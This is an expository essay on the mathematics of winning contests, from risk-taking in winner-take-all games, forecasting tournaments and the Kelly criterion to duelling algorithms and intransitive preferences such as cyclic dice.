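A player who scores 1 is well ahead of each rival's average. But the best of five such rivals scores 1.16 on average, so the player is behind when competing against all five.

In a large enough field, only the top of the distribution matters. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that in large groups evolution selects a lottery that *tail dominates* the others, meaning roughly that it has the better chance of reaching the highest levels, whatever its average. For example, a lottery that yields 2 with probability 0.01 and −100 otherwise tail dominates a sure 1. One player with this lottery among 199 who take the sure 1 wins with probability 0.01, twice the equal share of 0.005. If the entire population competes in a single match, improvements lower down may hardly matter. Dekel and Scotchmer compare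 an even chance of 1 or 2 with an even chance of 0 or 2. The first stochastically dominates the second, but in a huge match the winner almost always has a 2, so neither type can displace the other for long. They call their evidence for such evolution in humans "at best indirect".

*Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* (2004) covers contests in which a fixed proportion of the entrants win. An entrant's chances improve with more variance and less correlation with the others when fewer than half win, and with less variance and more correlation when more than half win. This follows from the rule for leaders and underdogs. In a large field with independent standard normal scores, if the top 10% win, the cutoff is about 1.28, so an average entrant is behind it. Raising this entrant's standard deviation from 1 to 3 increases their chance of winning from 10% to 33%.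 If the top 90% win, the cutoff is about −1.28, and the same change reduces their chance from 90% to 67%.

Milevsky and Salisbury (2004), in *Probabilistic Investing*, applied this reasoning to an annual contest in the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. Eight to ten entrants each picked one stock, and the highest return over the year won a coffee mug. They modelled a contest against two rivals whose stocks are equally volatile and uncorrelated. If all the stocks have the same expected return, an entrant's chance of winning is 28.2% with half the rivals' volatility, 33.3% with the same volatility, 39.8% with twice as much and 47.7% with ten times as much. At equal volatility, a correlation of −0.7 with both rivals' stocks raises the chance to 37.5%, and a correlation of +0.7 lowers it to 13.4%.

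The chance of winning approaches 50% as volatility grows, however many rivals there are, because an extremely volatile stock finishes far above the rest about half the time and far below them otherwise. Milevsky won in 2002 and 2003 with a version of this strategy. Over the seven contests completed when the paper was written, the stock with the highest measured volatility came first twice and last twice. This fits the theory, but seven contests are too few to test it, and the 1997 winner had the lowest measured volatility of that year's picks. Milevsky and Salisbury warn against copying the winners with real money. They suggest that making entrants pick two stocks and averaging the returns would remove much of the incentive to gamble.

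A laboratory experiment gives better evidence, because the experimenters could vary the prizes while keeping everything else the same. Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016), in *Grind or Gamble?*, put 237 people at the University of Copenhagen into groups of three. Each person's score was random, and they could pay to raise its mean or to widen its spread. The prizes always added up to 360 Danish crowns.

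| Prizes for first, second and third | Predicted extra spread | Average extra spread bought |
|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 0 | 4.8 |

People bought significantly more spread when the winner took everything, but the differences were much smaller than the theory predicts. Many paid for spread even when it was a waste of money. They bought less as they gained experience, and those who did well on a test of cognitive reflection also bought less, except under the winner-take-all prizes. Some of the gambling therefore looks like error rather than a response to the prizes.

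### Forecasting tournaments

Organizers of forecasting tournaments usually score forecasts with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters the highest expected score when they report what they believe. A common rule awards 1 − (y − x)², where y is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If only the top scorer wins a prize, however, forecasters may have a better chance of winning if they report probabilities that differ from their beliefs.

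Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, illustrate this with two forecasters who believe an event has a probability of 0.8 and 0.9, respectively. If both report honestly, the first wins the prize only if the event doesn't happen, which this forecaster considers 20% likely. By reporting 0.95 instead, the first forecaster would win whenever the event happens. This raises their chance of winning, by their own estimate, from 20% to 80%, and lowers their expected score only from 0.84 to 0.8175. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) shows more generally that forecasters who want to outdo a rival should typically push their probabilities towards 0 or 1.

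Some contestants do optimize for the prize. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He modelled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic way of choosing a winner always makes honesty strictly better than every alternative. Such a rule has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some reports must do equally well. Their solution is a lottery. With two forecasters and one event, each wins with probability

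½ + ½(own score − rival's score)

A forecaster's chance of the prize now rises linearly with their score, so maximizing the chance of winning also maximizes the expected score. In the example, the first forecaster expects to win with probability 0.505 by reporting 0.8 and 0.494 by reporting 0.95. However, even a clearly better forecaster wins a single lottery only slightly more often than the rival. For tournaments with many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 1.

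Even if everyone is honest, the top score may not belong to one of the best forecasters. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. In a contest between two people, the more accurate one usually won. For example, someone with a typical error of 10 points beat someone with a typical error of 15 points 78% of the time. But the winner of the whole tournament was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

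The best forecasters give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same score, while less accurate forecasters vary more and some of them get lucky. Aldous gives a simple case in which every event has a true probability of 0.5 and the lowest total squared error wins the tournament. Someone who always says 0.5 scores exactly 25. Someone who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random scores 26 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster around 15% of the time. The contestants' scores are independent in this case, so with a hundred such rivals, at least one will almost certainly score below 25.

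The result depends on having some near-perfect forecasters. When Aldous raised the range of errors to 15–45 points, the more accurate contestants were more likely to win, although the very best still won less often than one might expect. The model also assumes that contestants make independent errors, but in practice they often rely on the same incomplete evidence and err in the same direction, which makes a lucky outlier less likely. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, named its top 2% "superforecasters", and they remained highly accurate in the following years. This suggests that their results were not just luck, although the project had placed them in elite teams, which may have helped.

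## When both sides play to win

In most of the contests so far, one side chose while the benchmark or the rivals stayed fixed. If the rival also optimizes, a strategy that beats the rival's current one may lose to the rival's response. Game theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can win more often by changing only their own. When both players have the same options and a tie counts as half a win, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a win probability of at least one half against any opposing strategy. The guarantee covers only how often the player wins, so the average outcome may still be poor. Researchers have worked out how poor it can be in investing and algorithm design.

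### A fair bet against cash

Suppose Ann and Bob each start with 1 unit of money, and whoever ends with more wins. Ann keeps her cash. Bob takes the skewed lottery from the previous section, which gains 0.01 with probability 0.99 and loses 0.99 with probability 0.01. The bet is fair, so his expected wealth is still 1, but he beats Ann 99% of the time. Buying shares doesn't protect Ann if Bob knows her portfolio, because he can take the same bet first and then invest in the same portfolio, which leaves him 1% ahead of her 99% of the time.

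Ann is vulnerable because Bob knows exactly what he has to beat. She can fix this with a fair bet of her own, swapping her unit for a random amount U that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. If Bob ends with w, he has at least as much as Ann with probability w/2, or with certainty if w is above 2. Either way, the probability is at most w/2. Averaged over Bob's outcomes, it is at most half his expected wealth, and fair bets cannot raise his expected wealth above 1. He therefore wins at most half the time. Ann's draw works like the uniform benchmark discussed earlier, so finishing just above 1 no longer guarantees Bob a win.

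### The Kelly criterion

If shares or favourable bets are on offer, Bob can raise his expected wealth above 1, so Ann also needs a good portfolio. She needs the one that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, a rule called the *Kelly criterion* after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. When an investor reinvests everything, returns multiply from round to round, so their logarithms add. By the law of large numbers, the average logarithm per round approaches its expected value. Over enough independent rounds, the Kelly investor almost certainly ends up richer than someone who keeps to a portfolio with a lower expected logarithm.

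For a bet that multiplies the stake by r with probability p and otherwise loses it, Stiffelman (2026), in *Investing is Compression*, gives the Kelly stake as a share of wealth:

f = (pr − 1) / (r − 1)

A gambler who wins an even-money bet 57% of the time should therefore stake 14% of their wealth each time.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, considers a stock that turns 1 unit into 4 or 0.25 with equal probability, alongside cash that earns nothing. The Kelly portfolio puts half in each and multiplies wealth by 2.5 or 0.625. One good round and one bad round together multiply wealth by 1.5625, or 25% growth a round. Holding only the stock multiplies wealth by more on average each round, 2.125 against 1.5625, but one good round and one bad round leave wealth unchanged.

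### Bell and Cover's theorem

Bell and Cover (2011) proved in *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment*, first published in 1980, that Ann can guarantee herself a win probability of one half by combining the two steps. She swaps her unit for U and invests the result in the Kelly portfolio.

Let W* be the final wealth from 1 unit in the Kelly portfolio, and W the final wealth from 1 unit in any other portfolio. The proof rests on the inequality

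E[W/W*] ≤ 1

Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, derive it by mixing the two portfolios. Put a share λ of the money in the rival's portfolio and the rest in Kelly's. The mixture's expected logarithm exceeds that of the Kelly portfolio by

E[ln(1 + λ(W/W* − 1))]

For small λ, this is approximately λ(E[W/W*] − 1). E[W/W*] cannot be greater than 1, because then a small enough λ would give the mixture a higher expected logarithm than the Kelly portfolio, which has the highest of all. In Ziemba's example, the ratio of the stock to the Kelly portfolio is 1.6 in a good round and 0.4 in a bad one. For cash, the ratio is 0.4 in a good round and 1.6 in a bad one, so both ratios average exactly 1.

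Ann now ends with UW*. Bob may also gamble with his starting unit, turning it into a random amount V with mean at most 1 before he invests, so he ends with VW. He has at least as much as Ann when U ≤ VW/W*. Since U is uniform on 0 to 2 and independent of everything else, and V is independent of the market,

P(VW ≥ UW*) ≤ ½E[VW/W*] = ½E[V]E[W/W*] ≤ ½

Bob may know Ann's whole strategy, as long as he doesn't see her draw.

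Even without the draw, the Kelly portfolio limits a rival's chance of finishing far ahead. The ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly investor's, W/W*, averages at most 1, so the rival has at most a 50% chance of finishing with at least twice as much and at most a 10% chance of finishing with at least ten times as much. But for a 1% lead the limit is about 99%, so it hardly restricts Bob's wins by that margin. Ann has to randomize because a 1% lead counts as much in the contest as a tenfold one.

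The 1988 paper lets the prize be any nondecreasing function of the ratio between the players' wealth. Both players should hold the Kelly portfolio whatever the function is, and the function affects only how they gamble with their starting money. Neither should gamble with it if the prize is the ratio itself, but both must if the prize jumps where their wealth is equal, as it does when only wins count.

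The gamble lowers Ann's expected logarithm of wealth by 1 − ln 2, or 0.307, which is as bad for someone with logarithmic utility as losing 26% of their wealth. A round of Ziemba's example adds only 0.223, so after one round Ann is worse off on this measure than if she had kept her cash. However, Bell and Cover show that a single draw followed by the Kelly portfolio in every round is still optimal over many rounds, so the loss from the gamble stays fixed while the growth accumulates.

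They also solve the game without a market for players who start with unequal amounts. Suppose Ann has 2 units and Bob has 1. Ann multiplies her money by a uniform draw on 0 to 2, as before. Bob should take a gamble that leaves him with nothing half the time and with a uniform draw on 0 to 4 otherwise. He then wins a quarter of the time. As in the normal model, the player who is behind takes the bigger risk.

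### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson, an economist at MIT, spent decades arguing against the Kelly criterion. He accepted that a Kelly investor will very probably finish ahead, but said this does not make the strategy right for everyone, because a high probability of finishing ahead does not imply higher expected utility.

Ziemba, who corresponded with Samuelson, retells the argument with three investors. Tom's utility is the square root of his wealth, Dick's is its logarithm, and Harriet's is −1/wealth, which makes her the most cautious. Each can split their money between the stock and cash described above. The table shows the guaranteed growth factor per round that each investor would find as good as a given portfolio. It also shows Dick's chance of being ahead of the other two after 100 rounds.

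| Investor | Share in the stock | Value of own portfolio | Value of Dick's portfolio | Chance that Dick is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 1 | 1.563 | 1.406 | over 99.9% |
| Dick | 1/2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | – |
| Harriet | 2/9 | 1.111 | 1 | 96% |

Dick's portfolio will probably beat Harriet's, but to her it is no better than cash. The disagreement grows with the number of rounds. Over 100 rounds, she values her own portfolio as highly as a guaranteed 37,000-fold increase in wealth, while Dick's is still worth no more to her than cash. His portfolio does much worse than hers in rare long runs of bad luck, which her utility function weights heavily.

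Even a long series of favourable bets can lose money. Ziemba reports a simulation in which a gambler starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. The simulation was run 1,000 times. With full Kelly stakes, the median final wealth was 17,269, but 130 runs finished at or below 1,000, and the worst finished with 18. With half the Kelly stake, the median was 8,043, 46 runs finished at or below 1,000, and the worst finished with 145.

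Ziemba accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct but defends the criterion as a practical tool, often with reduced stakes, for people who make many favourable bets. He also cites Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, who observed that with probability one the Kelly investor is eventually ahead for good. Markowitz thought this justified saying that the strategy does better "in the long run", but added that it need not suit an investor with a finite life and money to spend soon. The criterion is optimal in the limit for someone whose utility depends on the growth rate they achieve, but this does not answer Samuelson's question, which was about the utility of final wealth.

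Samuelson considered the logarithm an arbitrary choice of utility function. Stiffelman makes the bolder claim that Bell and Cover's theorem proves otherwise, since it makes the Kelly portfolio optimal in competition even over a single round. The theorem does single out that portfolio for anyone who wants to outdo a rival, but Harriet doesn't want to, so it gives her no reason to adopt it. To get the theorem's guarantee, she would also have to swap her money for U, which she would consider as bad as certain ruin because the expected value of 1/U is infinite.

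### Duelling algorithms

In *Dueling algorithms*, Immorlica, Kalai and colleagues (2011) study the same conflict in problems from computer science. Two designers each choose a solution before a case is drawn at random, and the designer whose solution performs better in that case wins. In their *ranking duel*, a user wants one of n web pages, and two search engines each rank the pages, given the probability that each page is the one wanted. The engine that ranks the wanted page higher wins the user.

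Listing the pages in order of probability gives the best average position. A rival can beat this list by moving the most likely page from first place to last, which moves every other page up by one. The rival then wins every search except those for the page it moved. If the n pages are almost equally likely, the original list loses close to 1 − 1/n of all searches.

In *Price of Competition and Dueling Games*, Dehghani, HajiAghayi and colleagues (2016) give an example with three pages whose probabilities of being the one the user wants are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. If a search engine lists them from most to least likely, a rival that moves the first page to last wins 65% of searches, although the wanted page's average position worsens from 1.97 to 2.02. Every other order can be beaten the same way, so an engine must randomize its order to be safe.

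The number of possible orders grows too fast to check each one. Immorlica and colleagues instead describe a randomized list with a table of the chances that each page appears in each position. Any such table whose rows and columns each add up to 1 corresponds to some random mixture of orders, and the two engines' tables determine the win probability. A linear program of manageable size can then find an equilibrium.

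With three pages, we can solve the equations by hand. In equilibrium, each engine puts the most likely page first 36.6% of the time and last 36.6% of the time. Each of the other two pages also comes first as often as it comes last. Every page therefore has an average position of 2, the same as if the engines had shuffled the list at random. The loss is small because the best possible average was 1.97. If the probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, listing the pages in that order would be an equilibrium, since a rival that moved the first page down would lose 60% of searches.

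The user may even benefit from the competition. Immorlica and colleagues point out that someone who consults both engines needs only the better of the page's two positions. In the three-page example, two engines that randomize independently in equilibrium give this user an average position of 1.56, while two copies of the best list give 1.97.

Immorlica and colleagues also calculate how easily a rival can beat the standard solutions to other problems. The last column gives the largest share of contests that a rival can win in the worst case, or a range where they don't know the exact value.

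| Problem | Standard solution | Rival's win probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking pages | Order by probability | 1 − 1/n |
| Choosing a route | Lowest average travel time | 1 |
| Compressing data | Huffman coding | 2/3 to 3/4 |
| Searching a sorted list | Start in the middle and keep halving | 5/8 |
| Hiring | Skip the first 37%, then take the next candidate who beats all earlier ones | 0.51 to 0.82 |

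In the hiring duel, two employers interview identical pools of candidates in the same random order, and whoever hires the better candidate wins. They must decide on each candidate immediately, and each sees when the other hires. The standard rule maximizes a single employer's chance of hiring the best candidate, which is about 37%.

In equilibrium, an employer whose rival has already hired takes the first candidate who is better than the rival's. Otherwise, the employer hires as soon as the current candidate has at least a 50% chance of being better than everyone still to come. In a large pool, this means accepting the best candidate so far once half the interviews are over, and the second-best so far once about 71% are over. Hiring earlier would give the rival a better-than-even chance of finding someone better, while waiting longer would mean passing up a candidate who would win at least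 half the time.

### The price of competition

Immorlica and colleagues left open whether competition improves or degrades average performance. Dehghani and colleagues address this question with a ratio they call the *price of competition*. It is the average value users receive under the worst equilibrium strategy, divided by the best average value any strategy could give them. A ratio of 1 means competition does not lower the average value users receive. The definition assumes that each user stays with one provider, so it leaves out the benefit of consulting both.

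For the ranking duel, Dehghani and colleagues prove these bounds:

- If a page's value falls by the same amount with each position, the worst-case price lies between 0.612 and 0.833 for ten or more pages. Competition can therefore cost users at least 17% of the achievable value in some cases, but never more than 39%.
- If users care about the average position itself, where lower is better, equilibrium makes it at most three times the best possible.
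- If the value depends on the position in some other way, for instance because users look only at the first few results, they still receive at least a quarter of what is achievable.

The threefold limit follows from a limit on how often a less likely page can appear above a more likely one. Suppose a user wants page A with probability a and page B with a smaller probability b. In equilibrium, B appears above A at most 2b/a of the time. If A is ten times as likely as B, for example, B appears above A at most a fifth of the time. If B appeared above A more often than the limit allows, a rival could copy the strategy, swap the two pages in some of the lists where B comes first, and win more than half of all searches.

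The average position equals 1 plus the sum, over all pairs of pages, of the probability that the user wants the lower page in the pair. In the best list, the pair A and B contributes b. In equilibrium, it contributes at most a · (2b/a) = 2b from searches for A and at most b from searches for B, or 3b in total. Summed over all pairs, these bounds show that the average position is at most three times that of the best list.

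Other duels have no such limit. Immorlica and colleagues note that the compression duel can also represent two filing systems, where the one that finds a file in fewer steps wins. Suppose there are four equally likely files and each folder holds two items. A balanced system reaches every file in two clicks. A lopsided one reaches the first file in one click, the second in two and the others in three. The balanced system wins on two files, ties on one and loses on one, for a win probability of 0.625. It beats every other arrangement too, so it is the only equilibrium.

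Suppose users are impatient, and a file is worth 1 to them after one click, 0.01 after two and nothing after three. The balanced system gives them an average value of 0.01, while the lopsided one gives them 0.2525. Competition delivers about 4% of the achievable value, and this share approaches zero as the value of a two-click file approaches zero. Dehghani and colleagues prove that the price of competition in the compression duel has no positive lower bound, even for a fixed number of files. For searching a sorted list of n items, the worst-case price falls at least as fast as 1/n.

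### Why equilibrium limits some losses

Bob and the rival search engine both accept a rare large loss in exchange for many narrow wins. Randomizing protects against this tactic in both games. It requires no information about how much the margins matter, so the equilibrium stays the same however much people value them. Whether randomizing also serves those people depends on how closely the outcomes that win contests match the ones they value.

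In the investment game, the two objectives match well for someone like Ann, who cares about long-run growth. A rival can beat her more often only by raising the expected ratio of their wealth to the Kelly investor's, and the Kelly portfolio keeps that ratio at or below 1. Holding it sacrifices none of her growth, and the draw lowers her expected utility only once, by a fixed amount. Harriet values wealth differently, so her losses can grow without limit.

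The ranking duel limits the damage for a simpler reason. Every list has the same positions, so an engine can only go wrong by putting pages in the wrong order. If it often puts a much likelier page below a less likely one, a rival can win by swapping them. Designers of filing systems choose how many files to place at each depth, as well as which ones. Making one file reachable in a single click makes two others slower to reach, which loses more contests than it wins, so no competitor has a reason to do it, however much users would value that click.

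## Cycles in pairwise comparison

In the ranking duel, every fixed order of three almost equally likely pages loses to some other order, so an engine that kept switching to a winning order would never stop. The same can happen to one person who follows the rule "choose whichever option is more likely to turn out better". The rule gives a clear answer for each pair, but there may be no ranking of the options that is consistent with all the answers.

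Three unusual dice show how. Each has an average roll of 3.5.

- A: 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 1
- B: 5, 5, 5, 2, 2, 2
- C: 6, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3

B beats A when B rolls 5, or when B rolls 2 and A rolls 1, so its win probability is 1/2 + 1/12 = 7/12. C beats B whenever C rolls 6 and half the time when C rolls 3, which also gives 7/12. A beats C when A rolls 4 and C rolls 3, with probability 25/36. The three results form a cycle. The red, blue and green Grime dice, which Taylor describes on the mathematics blog *The Aperiodical*, have the same odds with different numbers on their faces.

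No utility function can produce this cycle. B would need a higher expected utility than A, C higher than B, and A higher than C, so A's expected utility would have to exceed itself. For the same reason, no method that ranks the dice by giving each a single score can produce it.

Yet beating a fixed, independent benchmark is a form of expected utility, so each column of the next table must rank the dice consistently.

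| Win probability | Against a copy of A | Against a copy of B | Against a copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.694 |
| B | 0.583 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| C | 0.306 | 0.583 | 0.500 |

The rankings are B, A, C in the first column, C, B, A in the second and A, C, B in the third. Comparing the dice in pairs changes the benchmark from one comparison to the next, so no single column describes all three choices. Three voters with these rankings would produce the same cycle by majority vote.

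### How strong a cycle can be

The mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described such cycles in 1959. Their example, according to Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, was a comparison of the strength of randomly selected steel bars. A simple family of lotteries shows how lopsided the odds can get:

- 4 with probability p, and 1 otherwise
- a sure 3
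- 5 with probability 1 − p, and 2 otherwise

The lottery on 4 or 1 beats the sure 3 with probability p, and the sure 3 beats the lottery on 5 or 2 with probability p. To complete the cycle, the lottery on 5 or 2 must beat the one on 4 or 1. It does so when it yields 5, or when it yields 2 and the other yields 1, which has probability (1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 1 − p². Raising p strengthens two links of the cycle and weakens the last. All three are equally strong when p = 1 − p², which gives

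p = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618

*Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* (Usiskin, 1964) showed that when three independent lotteries form a cycle, each beating the next, the smallest of the three win probabilities can be at most about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The limit rises to 2/3 for four lotteries and 0.732 for ten, and approaches 3/4 as the number grows.

Dependent lotteries can form stronger cycles. In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, Bar-Hillel and Margalit give an example with three equally likely states and dollar payoffs.

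| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| E | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| F | 200 | 300 | 100 |

D beats E in two of the three states, E beats F in two, and F beats D in two. All three gambles have the same payoff distribution. The smallest win probability in the cycle is 2/3, which is the highest possible minimum for three dependent options. For n options, Usiskin's upper bound on this minimum is (n − 1)/n.

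The states could also be criteria. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone who prefers one option to another if it ranks higher on at least eleven of a dozen equally important criteria. Even a rule this cautious can produce a cycle when there are twelve options.

Cycles are uncommon among lotteries in general. *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* (Butler, 2020) puts their frequency at up to 1 in 56 among triples of the kind used in the experiments below, versus 1 in 18 for comparable voting cycles.

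### Adding a third contestant

Suppose all three dice are rolled together and the highest wins. B is highest with probability 30/72, A with 25/72 and C with 17/72. A bettor should therefore choose B. But if A is removed, the bettor should switch to C, because C beats B in a two-way roll.

The switch happens because adding A takes wins from C but not from B. C beats B with probability 42/72, but this includes a 25/72 chance that C rolls 3, B rolls 2 and A rolls 4, in which case A wins. That leaves C with 17/72. B beats C only by rolling 5 against 3, and A never rolls above 4, so B keeps its full 30/72.

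The statistician Colin Blyth pointed out in 1972 that the favourite can change in this way even without a cycle. Cherry's *Apple Pie Paradox* works through Blyth's example of a diner who has rated pies for years on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Pie | Ratings | Average | Chance of being the best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3 for certain | 3.00 | 0.286 |
| Blueberry | 1 with probability 0.51, 5 with 0.49 | 2.96 | 0.382 |
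| Cherry | 2 with probability 0.56, 4 with 0.22, 6 with 0.22 | 3.32 | 0.332 |

In pairwise comparisons, apple pie beats blueberry 51% of the time and cherry 56% of the time, and cherry beats blueberry 62% of the time, so the ranking is apple, cherry, blueberry. Ranking the pies by their chance of being the best of the three reverses this order. A diner who wants the pie most likely to be the best on offer would therefore choose apple over blueberry, but switch to blueberry on learning that cherry is also available. Ranking by average quality gives a third order, with cherry first.

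Apple pie always scores 3, which is often enough to beat one other pie but rarely enough to beat the better of two. Extra rivals favour risk in winner-take-all contests for the same reason.

### Axioms for preferring the probable winner

Blavatskyy, in *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, worked out which axioms characterize someone who always prefers the likelier winner of two independent lotteries. The outcomes come from a finite list that the person can rank. Five axioms are necessary and sufficient:

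- Completeness, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.
- Continuity, as in the same theorem.
- Stochastic dominance: the person prefers a lottery that stochastically dominates another.
- Weak independence: take two pairs of lotteries, each pair equally good. If going from one lottery to the other shifts probability between outcomes in the same proportions in both pairs, mixing the pairs preserves the indifference.
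- Fanning-in: when the best outcome is almost certain, what matters is the chance of missing it, and hardly at all what comes instead. A matching condition applies when the worst outcome is almost certain.

The list omits transitivity and includes only a weaker form of independence. Weak independence still implies *betweenness*, meaning that any mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either. Blavatskyy reviews experiments in which roughly 68% to 76% of subjects usually respected betweenness, and argues that random error can account for most of the departures.

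Blavatskyy concedes that fanning-in is the least intuitive axiom. Suppose the possible prizes are 100, 99 and 0. Someone who follows the rule considers a 1% chance of getting 0 instead of 100 about as bad as a 1.01% chance of getting 99 instead of 100. The other lottery almost certainly yields 100, so 99 loses just as 0 does.

The dice show why full independence must be given up. The person prefers B to A. Suppose one coin decides between B and C, and a separate coin decides between A and C. Independence implies that the mixture with B is better, since C is the other branch in both. But the mixture with A wins with probability 79/144, or 55%, because the separate coins sometimes match A against C, and A wins most of those rolls. If a single coin decided both lotteries, and tails gave the same roll of C in each, the mixture with B would win 54% of the time.

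A function of two lotteries can represent these preferences, although a function of one cannot. Let X yield xᵢ with probability pᵢ, and let Y yield yⱼ with probability qⱼ. The person prefers X when

V(X, Y) = sum over i and j of pᵢqⱼψ(xᵢ, yⱼ)

is positive. Here ψ(x, y) measures the advantage of getting x when the alternative yields y, and ψ(y, x) = −ψ(x, y). The function V is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that swapping the lotteries reverses its sign, and *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in the probabilities of each lottery.

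Expected utility is the special case ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), because V then equals EU(X) − EU(Y). The rule that prefers the probable winner uses a ψ of 1 for a better outcome, 0 for a tie and −1 for a worse one. V is then the chance that X wins minus the chance that it loses, or 2W(X, Y) − 1. For the dice, V(B, A) and V(C, B) are both 1/6, and V(A, C) is 7/18.

Blavatskyy also shows that with only three possible outcomes the preferences are always transitive, so a cycle requires at least four outcomes. With three outcomes, the person is indifferent between getting the middle one for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst.

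### The link to regret theory

Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, uses the same formula. In their theory, ψ includes the regret of having missed something better and the pleasure of having avoided something worse. They assume that large differences weigh disproportionately. For x better than y and y better than z,

ψ(x, z) > ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z)

Expected utility makes the two sides equal. Under the most-probable-winner rule, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, which reverses the inequality.

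The three theories imply different preferences among the gambles D, E and F. D beats E by $100 in two states and loses by $200 in the other. Someone who counts wins therefore prefers D, while someone who feels a $200 loss more than two $100 gains prefers E. An expected-utility maximizer is indifferent because the gambles have the same payoff distribution. The same pattern holds for E against F and for F against D, so counting wins and avoiding regret both produce cycles, but in opposite directions.

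### The money pump

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is the *money pump*. Suppose someone owns die A and is about to roll it. A trader offers to exchange A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and charges a penny each time. If the owner accepts, they end up with the original die and three pence less. The argument has four premises:

1. The owner prefers B to A, C to B and A to C.
2. Anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay some small amount to exchange them.
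3. The owner judges each exchange by the same preferences, regardless of earlier trades.
4. Paying to return to the starting point is irrational.

According to Bar-Hillel and Margalit, the argument fails for a bettor who only wants to win, because owning a die is then worth nothing by itself. A bettor who has B in a match against A has no reason to buy C, which isn't in the match. If the trader offers to change the opponent as well, the bettor might pay to switch to A against C, which raises the chance of winning from 7/12 to 25/36. Although the bettor's preferences over dice are cyclic, those over matches are not, and the trading stops at A against C because no other match is better.

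The reply is weaker when the owner keeps whatever the die yields. If a roll of 4 pays £4, going round the cycle leaves the owner with the same lottery and less money. The owner could refuse to reconsider a die already given up, which stops the pump by denying premise 3. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that such stopping rules make the final choice arbitrary, since it depends on the order of the offers. The trader can make the owner end up with C by offering A against B first and then the winner against C. This control over the order also affects the bettor if someone else decides which dice are rolled against each other.

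Bar-Hillel and Margalit also report an exchange between Blyth and the statistician John Pratt. Blyth thought that a diner could reasonably prefer whichever pie was more likely to be tastier, even if this produced a cycle. Pratt replied that the paradoxes count against the criterion, not against transitivity. Bar-Hillel and Margalit agree with Blyth that people have a right to maximize what they like, but they doubt that anyone values pies this way. A diner eats the chosen pie, and most people would rather have a delicious pie that isn't the best on the tray than a horrible one that is.

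Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, reply to several arguments against cyclic choice and conclude that such choices can be justified. In one of their scenarios, retold by Butler and Pogrebna, a fund manager rewards a broker for choosing the better performer of two portfolios over the next year. The portfolios follow the family above, with p = 2/3 and returns in millions of dollars: 4 or 1, a sure 3, and 5 or 2. The broker should choose the 4-or-1 portfolio over the sure 3, and the sure 3 over the 5-or-2 portfolio. A broker who relied on transitivity would therefore choose 4-or-1 over 5-or-2 and win the reward with probability 4/9 instead of 5/9.

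The example shows that transitive preferences among portfolios can cost the broker money. It is less damaging to expected utility, because the broker receives the reward, not the returns. An expected-utility maximizer who assigns utility 1 to getting the reward and 0 to missing it would make the same three choices. The client receives the returns, so does not have the broker's reason to cycle. All three portfolios average 3 million, and a client who satisfies the axioms could rank them in a fixed order based on the client's attitude to risk.

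A stronger defence of cycles would have to show that comparisons matter even to someone who keeps the outcome. Baumann (2022) attempts this in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, arguing that choice is essentially comparative and that the utility of differences is non-linear. In the notation above, ψ(x, z) need not equal ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z). Expected utility requires them to be equal, so the main dispute is whether it is reasonable for them to differ.

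### Experiments on intransitive choice

In an early study, which Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe, Kenneth May (1954) asked 62 students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. One was very intelligent, plain and well off; another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Each candidate beat one of the others on two of the three criteria. Seventeen students gave cyclic answers, all in the direction that results from choosing whichever candidate is better on more criteria. Random errors would have produced cycles in both directions. The other 45 students ranked the candidates consistently, including 21 who ranked them by intelligence.

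Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 students at the University of Warwick 11 triples of money lotteries, each made up of a fairly safe lottery X, a sure amount Y and a riskier lottery Z. Each lottery listed three equally likely prizes in pounds, and the draws were independent. The students chose from every pair twice. After each round of pairs, they also ranked the three lotteries in each triple. Each student then played out one randomly selected decision for real money.

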